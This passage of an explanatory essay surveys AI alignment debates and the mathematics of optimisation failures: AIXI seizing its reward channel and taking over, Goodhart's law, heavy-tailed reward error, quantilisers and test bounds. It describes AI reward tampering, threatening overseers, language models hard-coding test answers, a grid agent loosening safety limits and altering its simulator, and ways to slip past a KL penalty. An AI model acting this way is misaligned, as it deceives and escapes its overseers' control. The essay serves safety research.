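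Hutter imagined the reward arriving through a device like a webcam or microphone. The programmers would control the signal and train the agent by sending high numbers when it did what they liked. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that the agent could get more reward by taking control of the signal from the programmers. In Yudkowsky's account, the agent builds nanotechnology and takes over the universe so that nobody can ever interrupt the signal.

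Some invented figures show why this plan earns the agent more reward than obedience. Suppose that each reward lies between 0 and 1, that the agent has a million steps left, and that its fairly satisfied programmers give it 0.9 a step. If it obeys, it earns 900,000. If it instead spends 10,000 steps seizing the reward channel, earning nothing meanwhile, and then gives itself 1 at every step, it earns 990,000. If a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, the takeover is worth trying once its chance of success exceeds about 91%. Below that, the agent obeys, so programmers who watched it would learn little about what it would do with better odds.

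Yudkowsky stresses that AIXI would be working as specified when it does this. The formula includes only the number that comes down the channel, and the programmers' approval was just the usual way of producing that number. He considers AIXI remarkable as the first formal design for a general intelligence and the first for which someone could explain how it would kill everyone and have others agree that the specification implied this.

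### An AI that wants to compress its data

At a Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI with the goal of improving the compression of its sensory data would be motivated to do science and create art. The idea is attractive because someone who discovers a law of motion can replace a long table of planetary positions with a short formula and a few starting values.

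But an AI with this goal could do much better by building devices that encrypt long streams of zeros or ones and later reveal the key. A well-encrypted stream of zeros looks random, so at first the AI can't compress it. Once it has the key, it can replace the whole stream with the key and an instruction to encrypt that many zeros. With a 256-bit key, a billion bits shrink to a few hundred plus a short program. The AI has learned nothing about the world, and it can repeat the trick with a new key as often as it likes.

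Yudkowsky suspects that Schmidhuber was reluctant to look for anything that would score higher than the activities he already valued. He compares this to programmers who invent their own encryption by combining a file with a short, repeated secret string. They picture an attacker who sees gibberish and gives up, but the method is trivial to break. Yudkowsky also points out that claiming an objective f leads to doing science, s, means claiming that no other possible result scores higher, or f(s) ≥ f(x) for every possible x. The encrypted streams are an x for which this is false.

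Yudkowsky criticises plans to control AIs by setting them against each other on similar grounds. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The plans assume that the AIs will stay stuck in mutual betrayal. Yudkowsky thinks that two superintelligences would keep looking for a way out, and he points to formal work showing that programs can reliably cooperate in this game.

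The compression example refutes Schmidhuber's claim about the best possible result, but it shows less about any machine that somebody might build. A limited AI might never think of encrypted streams and might do science because that was the best option it had found. The counterexample matters in practice only if the system searches widely enough to find such options and chooses its actions by their score. Most of the later disagreement is about those two conditions.

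### The omnipotence test

An agent like AIXI obeys as long as its chances of a takeover are poor, but Yudkowsky, in *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), rejects keeping an AI weak as a way to keep it safe. He asks designers to suppose that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome directly. A design passes if the AI would stay aligned, or would at least avoid catastrophe or fail safely. AIXI fails, and so does the compressing AI if people would be in the way of its encryption devices.

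An AI that fails the test ranks some outcome above everything people would accept, and it may search for a way to bring that outcome about. Yudkowsky thinks nobody should program such a search, however unlikely it is to succeed. He has compared a design that requires people to outwit the AI to a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast. Like the hashed password file, a design that passes the test no longer depends on a guess. In the AI's case, the guess would be about which facts it can't discover and which options it doesn't have.

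The test is easy to apply to a formula, because a formula ranks every outcome. A trained neural network may not have such a ranking, and if it does, nobody can read it off. People might also fail the test. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who published a long critique of Yudkowsky's views in 2023, argues that any human being, however moral, would act badly under enough pain, starvation or exhaustion. He thinks the important question is whether a person or an AI steers towards or away from situations that would break its values, and he doesn't conclude that all humans are unaligned. One of his readers replied that humans aren't very well aligned at the extremes, and that the extremes matter if a single entity is going to make every important decision. An AI could pass Yudkowsky's version of the test without perfect values if it shut down safely when its situation changed drastically.

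### When training produces a different goal

AIXI and the compressing AI pursue exactly the objectives their designers wrote down. An Arbital commenter, apparently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, distinguished this from training a system on X and getting one that wants Y. He thought most serious people would accept the second problem as real, and might even agree that it happens generally, but he didn't think they would agree that it resembles security work. He also noticed that Yudkowsky often applied the security mindset where no intelligent adversary existed yet, for example to argue that a sophisticated search for high-scoring outputs would tend to find outputs designed to influence the outside world.

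Yudkowsky replied that the first problem resembles cryptography because designers have to compete with the AI at searching the options. If they rule out one bad option, the AI will tend to choose the nearest one they haven't blocked. For instance, if AIXI's programmers added a penalty for touching the reward cable, its next-best plan might be to threaten the person who sends the signal.

On the second problem, he thinks that most obvious ways of training a system for X will produce something else, Y. Even a program trained to play Go ends up optimising something only related to Go. With some work, its designers can make that target close enough to winning that the program wins, but Go is a small, closed world. For an AI acting in the real world, he wants designers to write down why they think the remaining gap between X and Y is narrow, and to let other people look for flaws in their reasoning.

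That is good advice, but it doesn't settle whether the gap is as hard to close as the holes in a new cipher. Cryptographers expect a new cipher to fail because they have broken so many. Yudkowsky's argument about training relied heavily on one example, the evolution of humans, who don't pursue reproductive success for its own sake.

Pope disputes that example. Evolution selected genes, which set up the brain's way of learning, and children don't inherit what their parents learned, whereas training directly adjusts what a network has learned. Pope therefore regards ancestral and modern humans as two learners with different experience, and thinks we can infer little from the difference between them about how one trained system will behave in new situations. Christiano has suggested animal breeding as a better comparison. If people were carefully bred to be friendly and to accept correction,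 he would expect them to stay that way across the current range of human behaviour, though he thinks the process could plausibly fail far beyond current human abilities. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI devoted a chapter of their 2025 book to the opposite view.

### Does training have an adversary?

Pope's main objection to the security analogy is that nobody is attacking the training process. In computer security, a defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt to it. A training method that produces good values 99% of the time keeps its success rate, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to improve its score, doesn't change to defeat the method. Pope thinks developers could raise that rate to nearly 100%, for instance by training several networks and having them check one another.

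He accepts that users attack chatbots with trick prompts, and wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT failed quickly against a clever one. But the attacks came from users, and ChatGPT wasn't steering ordinary conversations towards prompts that would make it break its rules. He also concedes that a sufficiently bad failure would create a hostile AI, but he doesn't think this future possibility makes present work on an AI's values adversarial.

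Pope also considers machine learning too strange a field for intuitions borrowed from other fields. Swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense or a security hole, and a rocket explodes if a fuel tank is randomly doubled in size. But neural networks often keep working when researchers rearrange their parts, and they tend to improve as they get bigger. A reader objected that researchers don't alter networks at random either, and that random changes would damage them too.

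Even if networks tolerate most changes, that is reassuring only about accidents. The 32-byte marker in an email attachment was also safe against chance, but someone who knew how the program generated it could still defeat it. The second step of Yudkowsky's argument depends on how a network responds to inputs that someone, or something, has selected because they make it fail. ChatGPT's trouble with clever prompts is some evidence that a network can tolerate most changes and still fail on such inputs.

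Pope also objects that alignment researchers, unlike security researchers, mostly lack clear signals that a design is broken. A security researcher can usually demonstrate a break, for example by reading a secret file, and the security field has established ways of judging what the break means. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building AIs that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then rewarding more advanced AIs when people are happy. Yudkowsky answered that such an AI would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's plan would have worked, but he doesn't think Yudkowsky refuted it. Yudkowsky's reply assumes that an AI trained with a reward will try to maximise that reward, which Pope thinks is false.

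Pope's other example is the "optimisation demon", a self-reinforcing pattern that exploits flaws in a search process and takes it over. One researcher built an example where gradient descent produced a demon, but the set-up was very unlike normal training and had only 16 dimensions, meaning 16 numbers for the search to adjust. About two and a half years later, Ulisse Mini raised this to 1,000, still far fewer than in any real network, and got very different results. This weakly suggested that demons become rarer as the number of dimensions grows. People still disagreed about what either result meant for real systems.

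Everybody could agree on AIXI's flaw because its definition states what it maximises, but nobody can build AIXI. Hibbard, by contrast, described a training process that people could build, so the argument about his plan was over what training does to an AI.

One reader objected that computer security differs from ordinary software engineering because it involves a system that is "thinking back", and that an AI, being intelligent, could do that too. Pope answered that the laws governing training do not think back. He saw the real problem as preventing AIs from gaming their specifications, and said that researchers had made enormous progress on it. A language model that learns a task from a limited set of examples can pick up a shortcut that happens to fit them, but models that have first read much more text are more likely to pick up the general linguistic rule. An onlooker remarked that the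 minds produced by training might think back even if the laws governing it don't.

The same reader gave the best reply to Pope, accepting that training isn't trying to trick anybody but pointing out that it is still a search through possible programs for one that scores well on the data. Whether that program turns out hostile depends mostly on the data and scoring rule its designers chose. If most choices lead to a misaligned AI, as this reader believed, designers need the security mindset before training starts. Pope had also remarked that the security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children, and the reader, who lived with three small children, replied that people do childproof their homes.

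By the end of this exchange, the two sides agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary and that gradient descent is not one. They disagreed about how many reasonable choices of data set and scoring rule would lead to a misaligned AI. Neither side had an estimate based on measurements, which a thought experiment can't provide.

### Do trained agents want reward?

Alex Turner, whose conversations with Pope led to the idea, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that AIXI is a poor guide to the agents people actually train. He agrees that AIXI would kill its makers to secure its reward, unless no action could change that reward, as with a constant. But he says that in reinforcement learning, the standard method of training by reward, the reward strengthens whatever processes inside the agent led to the rewarded action.

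Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens its habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up. Turner sees no particular reason for training to create a desire for reward, just as training in a blue room needn't create a desire for blue walls. If the robot later learns that a button controls its reward, pressing the button would train it to press the button more. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish has a reason not to press it, because afterwards it would care less about rubbish.

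Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms arrive at the behaviour that maximises reward. One of these, value iteration, keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each situation and repeatedly passes high values back to the situations that lead there. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would eventually spread back to the agent's current situation, and the agent would travel to get it. Turner replies that such guarantees don't apply to agents in the real world, because an agent that tried every action even once would soon kill itself. Real agents leave some actions untried, just as people can go through life without trying cocaine.

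Christiano disagreed in the comments. He argued that once a system understands the world well, it will get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour reward-seeking over time. Incomplete exploration would prevent this only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden gave an example where they don't match. When people rate an AI's answers, the AI can almost always get a slightly higher rating by working out which answer they will rate highest. Steve Byrnes defended part of Turner's view. He argued that reward and task completion may coincide in the first examples, and that an agent that came to care about the task at that stage might later recognise and avoid experiences that would change what it cares about.

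Turner later restricted the essay's argument to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of having it plan with a separate model of its surroundings. A critic replied that even these methods can produce a network that learns to plan for reward internally. The argument's scope therefore depends on what a particular network learns, and knowing which type of training method was used isn't enough to determine that.

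Even if Turner is right, his argument removes only one of the two problems Christiano separated. Turner uses human evolution to show that selecting for reward needn't produce reward-seekers, while Yudkowsky uses the same example to show that training for X yields something that wants Y. If an AI doesn't care about its reward, its designers still have to find out what it does care about. Turner accepts this, and wants researchers to study how training shapes an agent's thinking instead of looking for an objective that would be safe to maximise.

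Turner also uses thought experiments to reject designs. In one, a mother wants her son to work hard and behave well, but he cares only about how she would rate his plans. At first this makes no difference. As he gets cleverer, he notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher and that time spent near the teacher improves her ratings. A superintelligent version of the boy would look for an argument, or a string of meaningless symbols, that made her give him ten million out of ten. Turner finds the same problem whether the goal is making diamonds, petting dogs or playing noughts and crosses, and concludes that the fault is in making an AI optimise an evaluator's verdict. Yudkowsky reaches much the same conclusion about such designs by the same method.

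Turner now thinks direct reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He hadn't taken into account that chatbots learn from huge amounts of text before any training by reward, so they already know what reward is and have read stories about AIs that crave it. He maintains that the cheating seen in the language models of 2025 was different from direct reward-seeking. Those models found unintended ways to appear to complete a task, such as writing the expected answers into a program so that it passed its tests, and they hardly ever tampered with the reward itself.

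Some of his readers doubted that it matters much whether an AI wants its work to score well or wants the reward signal itself. The two will cheat in most of the same situations, and in ordinary use there may be no signal to seize. Others thought the difference changes what developers should do. If an AI wanted the reward itself, developers would have less reason to worry about what its goal was and more reason to protect the reward system from it.

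## The mathematics of how optimisation finds rare cases

The second step of Yudkowsky's argument is that strong optimisation reaches cases that chance would not. This claim about probability is true only under certain conditions.

### Guessing and searching

In MIRI's dialogue, Coral explains the claim with the example of a program that takes one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits. It has 2<sup>8000</sup> possible inputs, which she rounds to 10<sup>2400</sup>. Suppose that 10<sup>100</sup> of them make the program do something its designer did not intend. Then only one input in 10<sup>2300</sup> is bad. If the program had received a billion random inputs a second since the beginning of the universe, it would have processed about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> of them, and the chance that any were bad would be about 1 in 10<sup>2273</sup>.

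An attacker who learns something from each attempt can do far better. Suppose an input is bad whenever its first 955 bytes match a particular pattern, which makes bad inputs about as rare as in Coral's example. Nobody could guess the whole pattern at once, but if the program has the same timing leak as the password checker in Arbital's story, the attacker can find it one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so this takes at most 955 × 256 = 244,480 guesses, or about a quarter of a millisecond at a billion guesses a second.

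The attacker's whole advantage comes from the feedback. An attacker with the same computer but no information about which guesses are close would do no better than chance. Rarity therefore protects a system against accidents, but not against a search guided by feedback. Gradient descent gets this kind of feedback at every step, but only about the score. Coral adds that if a system has no bad states, the attacker's intelligence makes no difference.

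### Choosing the best of many

Even a search without such clues makes uncommon results more likely, because it keeps the best option it sees. Scott Garrabrant (2018), in *Optimization Amplifies*, illustrates this with a million random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single number exceeds 4 with probability p, about 0.0032%. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which also counts numbers below −4.) The largest of n numbers exceeds 4 with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

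| Numbers to choose from | Chance that the largest exceeds 4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0032% |
| 100 | 0.32% |
| 10,000 | 27% |
| 100,000 | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99999999% |

Somebody who looked at a hundred numbers would probably not see one above 4, while a search through a million would almost always find one.

This amplification has two limits. First, the chance can never exceed n × p, so a search that only samples and compares would in practice never find one of Coral's bad inputs. Sampling can make uncommon failures likely, but finding failures this rare requires a search with feedback. Second, selection makes a rare failure more likely only if the failure raises the score or comes with something that does. If one number in a million were printed in red at random, the largest would still be red only one time in a million.

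Garrabrant's other example is about a small error in the target. An optimiser draws n random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and chooses the one furthest from 0.499. Any number above 0.998 is further from 0.499 than a number below 0.499 can be. If at least one number is above 0.998, the optimiser chooses a high number, and if none is, it is equally likely to choose a high or a low one. The probability of choosing a high number is therefore 1 − 0.998<sup>n</sup>/2. If the target moves to 0.501, the probability of choosing a low number is the same.

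| Numbers to choose from | High number wins, target 0.499 | High number wins, target 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 49% |
| 100 | 59% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | almost certain | almost impossible |

With ten numbers, a tester would need thousands of trials to notice that the targets differ, but with a million the targets give opposite results. Garrabrant, however, chose a target for which the two ends of the range score almost equally. Moving a target from 0.300 to 0.302 would change nothing, because the winner would be close to 1 either way. Strong selection magnifies a small error in the objective when two very different options score almost equally well, and designers often won't know whether their problem has such options.

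### The puzzle of 82,000

Garrabrant introduces these examples with a puzzle about how much certainty is enough. The number 82,000 is the smallest number greater than 1 that consists only of 0s and 1s when written in each of bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. Mathematicians would call it an open question whether any larger number does so in bases 2 through 6.

A scientist would say that there is no such number. Fewer than 2<sup>k</sup> numbers have k digits in base 6 and use only 0s and 1s there. Each has at least k digits in base 5, and if those digits behave as if random, each is a 0 or a 1 with probability 2/5. So the expected number of solutions with k digits is below 2<sup>k</sup> × (2/5)<sup>k</sup>, or (4/5)<sup>k</sup>. People have checked all numbers up to 2,000 digits. If those are base-6 digits, the expected number of solutions beyond them is less than 1 in 10<sup>190</sup>.

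Garrabrant would rather bet the world on the scientist's answer than accept a 1% chance of destroying it. But he argues that AI alignment calls for more of the mathematician's precision, because optimisation turns small probabilities into large ones. One reader objected that the puzzle supports the opposite conclusion, because the number either exists or doesn't and a superintelligence can't change that. The reader thought some bets in alignment might be just as good.

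The reader is right about the puzzle, because the scientist's estimate already covers every candidate that a search could examine, so a better search would not make it less reliable. In Coral's example, by contrast, bad inputs are a tiny share of the total, but there are still 10<sup>100</sup> of them. A designer who faces a strong search should therefore ask how many bad cases it can reach, not what fraction of all cases are bad. Showing that the expected number is far below one would be a good reason for confidence, even without a proof. Garrabrant doesn't demand certainty either. He calls it "an impossibly high standard" and wants researchers to understand AI systems as well as engineers understand steam engines or rockets.

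### Goodhart's law

In these examples the searcher wants exactly what the score measures. An AI's designers usually have only a proxy for what they want, and optimising the proxy can produce results that score well but aren't what they want. This tendency is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

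Garrabrant divides the ways this happens into four kinds:

- **Regressional:** the proxy is a noisy measure, so choosing the highest score also selects lucky noise.
- **Extremal:** the search reaches unusual cases where the proxy and the goal are no longer related as before.
- **Causal:** raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal, because something else caused both. In an example from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, informative answers tend to be longer, so a system that learns to favour length produces longer answers that are no better.
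- **Adversarial:** an agent manipulates the proxy on purpose.

According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the four kinds of Goodhart failure tend to appear in roughly this order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. Adversarial failures are especially hard to see early, because an adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that Goodhart's law becomes very broad if it includes the regressional kind. The objection matters here because ordinary regression is usually harmless.

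A proxy score can be written as U = V + X, where V is an option's true value and X is the error in measuring it. If V and X are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, then on average half of any high score is true value and half is error. The highest-scoring of a million options will have a score of about 6.9 and a true value of about 3.4. That is only half of what the score suggested, but a random option would have a true value of 0 on average, so optimising the proxy was still well worth it.

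A failure at the extremes comes from using a pattern outside the range where it applies, rather than from noise in the original data. For example, among people who take one or two tablets of a painkiller, those who take two may feel better, but that pattern is no guide to the effect of taking 200.

### Light and heavy tails

The frequency of very large errors determines whether a strong search gives disappointing results or useless ones. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Under a standard normal distribution, a value above 10 is almost impossible. If the chance of exceeding x is instead 1/x³, a value above 10 occurs on average once in a thousand draws.

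*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves what happens when someone keeps only options with U above a threshold and raises that threshold without limit. Both of its results assume that error and true value are independent and that true value has a finite average.

If the tail of the error falls faster than any exponential, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the remaining options also rises without limit. But if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently thinner tail, this average eventually falls back to that of a random option. "Sufficiently thinner" means that the chance of a true value above t, divided by the chance of an error above t, shrinks to zero as t grows, even when multiplied by t<sup>p</sup> for some p greater than 1. The proof also requires a slightly stronger form of heavy tail, in which a large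 sum of two errors almost always comes from one huge error rather than two moderate ones.

A small calculation shows the difference. The true value is standard normal in both columns. The error is standard normal in the first column. In the second, it exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1.

| Score above | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
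| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With normal error, the most likely way to score 10 is for true value and error to contribute about 5 each. With heavy-tailed error, a single error of 10 is far more likely than any combination that includes a large true value. The second column would mislead a tester, because weak selection works quite well and only stronger selection fails. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" here to mean only that the optimisation gains nothing, so the winners are no worse than random options.

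Developers who train chatbots on human ratings usually try to prevent such failures with a penalty for changing the model too much. They train the chatbot to get high scores from a reward model, a network that scores its answers in place of a human judge. From each score they subtract an amount proportional to the KL divergence of the trained chatbot from the original. If the original gives an answer with probability Q and the trained version gives it with probability P, the KL divergence is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all answers, which is zero if the two versions are identical.

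With the heavy-tailed error from the table, this penalty is easy to evade. The chance of an error above 10 million is 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>. If training raises that chance to 1 in 100,000 and leaves everything else almost unchanged, the average score rises by about 150, because the average error in those cases is 15 million. The KL divergence is only about 0.0004, and the true value doesn't improve. With normal error, raising the average by 150 through error alone would require a KL divergence of at least 11,250. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, some change to the model makes the average arbitrarily high while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They don't claim that training would find this change, since other changes can score just as well.

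They also examined two publicly available reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result for random text. A search for text with unusually high scores didn't find anything like the evasion above. Using its best result in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. But they searched only a tiny part of more than 10<sup>2000</sup> possible texts, so they couldn't rule out rare inputs with enormous scores.

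### When errors follow the true value

Light-tailed error guarantees a good result only if the error is independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think that in practice it is not. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already measured true quality falling as optimisation increased. One explanation is that the error was not independent of true quality.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value, yet strong selection still fails. The true value is standard normal. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 have a normal error with standard deviation 2, and the proxy measures all other options perfectly. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to mediocre options with large positive errors, because options good enough to earn those scores without error are much rarer. The winners' average true value tends to 1, not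 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because the mediocre options closest to 1 need the smallest errors to score highly. Stronger selection therefore eventually stops improving the average.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, obtained a formula for the case in which true value and error are jointly normal. If they have variances a and b and covariance c, the average true value of options with scores above a high threshold m is approximately

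m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi require the true value to vary more than the error, so that a is greater than b. Optimisation then always helps, although the correlation between score and true value among the top options falls to zero. They call this "benign". If the condition fails, optimisation can do harm even when there is no heavy tail. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the error varies more than the value and tends to be high when the value is low. The fraction is then −0.25, so higher scores mean lower true value.

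Heavy-tailed error can also make optimisation harmful, not just wasteful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example where large errors usually accompany small true values. The true value is never negative and averages 1, but in one version of the example, options that score above 100 have an average true value of only about 0.0001. They also found that a thinner-tailed error made the true value fall faster in this example. A designer therefore could not predict how bad the result would be from the heaviness of the tail alone. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes optimisation as useful when the goal has the heavier tail and progressively worse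 as the error's tail thickens, but this ranking applies only to the distributions its sources studied.

### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a proxy must contain before a very capable AI can safely maximise it. They consider AIs that a designer rewards for outcomes, whatever actions produce them. In their model, doing nothing useful or acting at random is fairly safe, because causing a disaster takes skill. They define a catastrophe as an outcome whose value is below a threshold, which lies between the value of such uninformed behaviour and the much lower value of skilfully pursuing an arbitrary goal.

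Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its designers reward it for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them and changes the simulator so its code still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

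Their main theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information about the designer's preferences that a safe proxy must contain:

information ≥ (1/α) × D(v, ε)

Here α is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. The threshold for catastrophe is v, and ε is a slightly raised estimate of what an agent achieves by pursuing an arbitrary goal. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and ε. Roughly, D measures how hard it is to identify a safe outcome, and 1/α is how many safe outcomes the designer must identify before one is achievable.

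Suppose v is 0.5, ε is one in a million and α is one in a billion. D is then about 9 bits, so the designer must supply at least 9 billion bits, or about a gigabyte. Nobody could write that much by hand, but it is not an impossible amount of data. Marklund and colleagues guess that specifying a single outcome could take terabytes, so they expect a real coding agent to need far more than a gigabyte, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes, though nobody has measured either quantity.

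The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Machine learning works only because this assumption is usually false. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes with identical values, and argue that the amount needed could still be prohibitive if no group is easy to reach. But the extension still assumes that the value of one group reveals nothing about the value of another. The theorem supports Yudkowsky's third step, that designers can't list the dangers in advance, for an AI that maximises a fixed objective extremely well and learns little about what people value beyond the examples they give it.

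### Limiting the search

If strong optimisation causes the trouble, a designer might use less of it. Marklund and colleagues prove a result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any limit on how much information the proxy contains, there is a proxy that does better than uninformed behaviour when optimised to the right level, provided that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding that level.

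The type of limit matters as well as its strength. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare answers more severely. In the earlier example, training multiplied the probability of an error of over 10 million by 10<sup>16</sup>, at a KL divergence of 0.0004. The Rényi divergence of order 2 for the same change is about 25. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the proxy reward finite for a family of distributions that includes some heavy tails, though not ones as heavy as 1/x³. This stops a model from gaining unlimited reward through rare errors, but it doesn't guarantee a good true value.

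The score of the best of n answers grows at most in proportion to (ln n)<sup>1/θ</sup>, where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. Going from 100 answers to a million multiplies this limit by 1.7 for normal-like tails, where θ is 2, and by 9 when θ is 0.5. If the error has the heavy tail, most of the extra score is worthless.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a stricter limit called a quantiliser, announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Her example was an AI told to make money on the stock market, which would take the most profitable action even if it caused a crash. A quantiliser instead starts with a base distribution of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as what human traders do. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how common each action is in the base distribution. A 0.1-quantiliser picks from the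 top 10%.

This limits the harm even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. Actions outside the top fraction get probability zero. The others become at most 1/q times as likely as before, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If each action has a hidden cost c(a) that is never negative, then

expected cost = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) c(a) / q = (base cost) / q

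Suppose one human action in a million causes a loss of $1 million, so the expected loss is $1 per action. A 0.1-quantiliser can't make any action more than ten times as likely as it is for a human, so its expected loss is at most $10. If the disastrous action also scores highest, a maximiser takes it every time and loses $1 million. The quantiliser's limit would also prevent the evasion of the KL penalty.

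A safer quantiliser achieves a lower average proxy score. If the proxy scores of human actions follow a normal distribution, the top 10% average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean and the top 1% average 2.7. Choosing from the top 1% instead of the top 10% raises the average score by 0.9 standard deviations but makes the limit on expected harm ten times higher. The limit can also grow quickly over a long task. If a quantiliser chooses each of ten steps separately with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of steps could become up to 10<sup>10</sup> times as likely as it would be if a human chose them.

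Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee also depends on what the proxy leaves out. The guarantee holds if the unmeasured effects are only harmful, or if their benefits have a known limit. If unmeasured benefits can be arbitrarily large, they may offset equally large harms in the average over human actions. The top 10% might then contain the harms without the benefits, so the quantiliser has no guarantee.

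Carey also tried quantilisers in three simple simulated tasks, each with a misleading proxy. In one, a one-legged hopper was supposed to travel forwards, but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards. A maximiser made the hopper lean until it fell over. Quantilisers achieved a better true score than maximisers in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation of humans only in the hopper task, when they imitated the top 1% of human attempts. In the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

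The base distribution is the hardest part to supply. *Embedded Agency* compares a quantiliser to someone picking at random from a heap of apples in which only one is rotten, then raises the question of where designers would get a distribution they could trust. Human behaviour is a natural choice for tasks people already perform, but few human actions would show how to cure a disease that nobody can yet cure. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), methods that uniformly weaken optimisation would probably reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. The paper describes a more promising approach, training a system without rewarding it for distant consequences, which removes the incentive for elaborate plans but leaves short-term performance intact.

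### An AI that is unsure of its goal

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubted that powerful AIs would search for extremes. He thought an AI with a simple, explicit goal would keep breaking common-sense rules and become useless long before it reached human-level intelligence. He expected a successful AI to behave more as if it were uncertain about its goal. Strange and extreme outcomes tend to be good for only a few possible goals, so an AI that considered many goals would usually avoid them. It might also learn caution from people, and could easily learn that they don't want to die.

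Suppose an AI gives equal weight to 100 guesses about what its users want. An ordinary plan scores 10 under every guess. An extreme plan scores 1,000 under one guess and −100 under the other 99, for an average of −89, so the AI chooses the ordinary plan. But if the extreme plan scores 20,000 under the one guess, its average is 101 and the AI chooses it. So uncertainty about what users want protects against extreme plans only if no single guess can outweigh all the others.

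A designer could cap the scores to prevent this, but Kwa and colleagues note that capping can itself misstate the goal. A trading system with capped rewards, for example, would have no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing.

Averaging over many guesses has the same strengths and weaknesses as averaging over many measurements. With 100 independent, normally distributed errors, the average has a typical error a tenth as large as a single guess does, and almost all of a high score is true value. If each error has the heavy tail from the earlier table, averaging makes a very large error about 10,000 times less likely. But the tail keeps its shape, so a strong enough search still selects for error. If all 100 guesses omit the same thing, the average omits it too. Shah's argument is therefore strongest for things that every reasonable guess would include, such as human survival.

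Shah agreed that powerful AI would need very low failure rates, but he distinguished this from making it secure against an adversary. He hoped that developers would see smaller failures first and learn from them. He assumed that AI would improve gradually, and said he would be much less optimistic if he expected a sudden jump.

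## What testing can and cannot establish

Shah hoped that developers would see small failures and learn from them before large ones happened. Whether they can do so depends on what their tests can detect. If developers test an AI many times and see no failures, they learn something about how often it fails, but less than they might think.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every use, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

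(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

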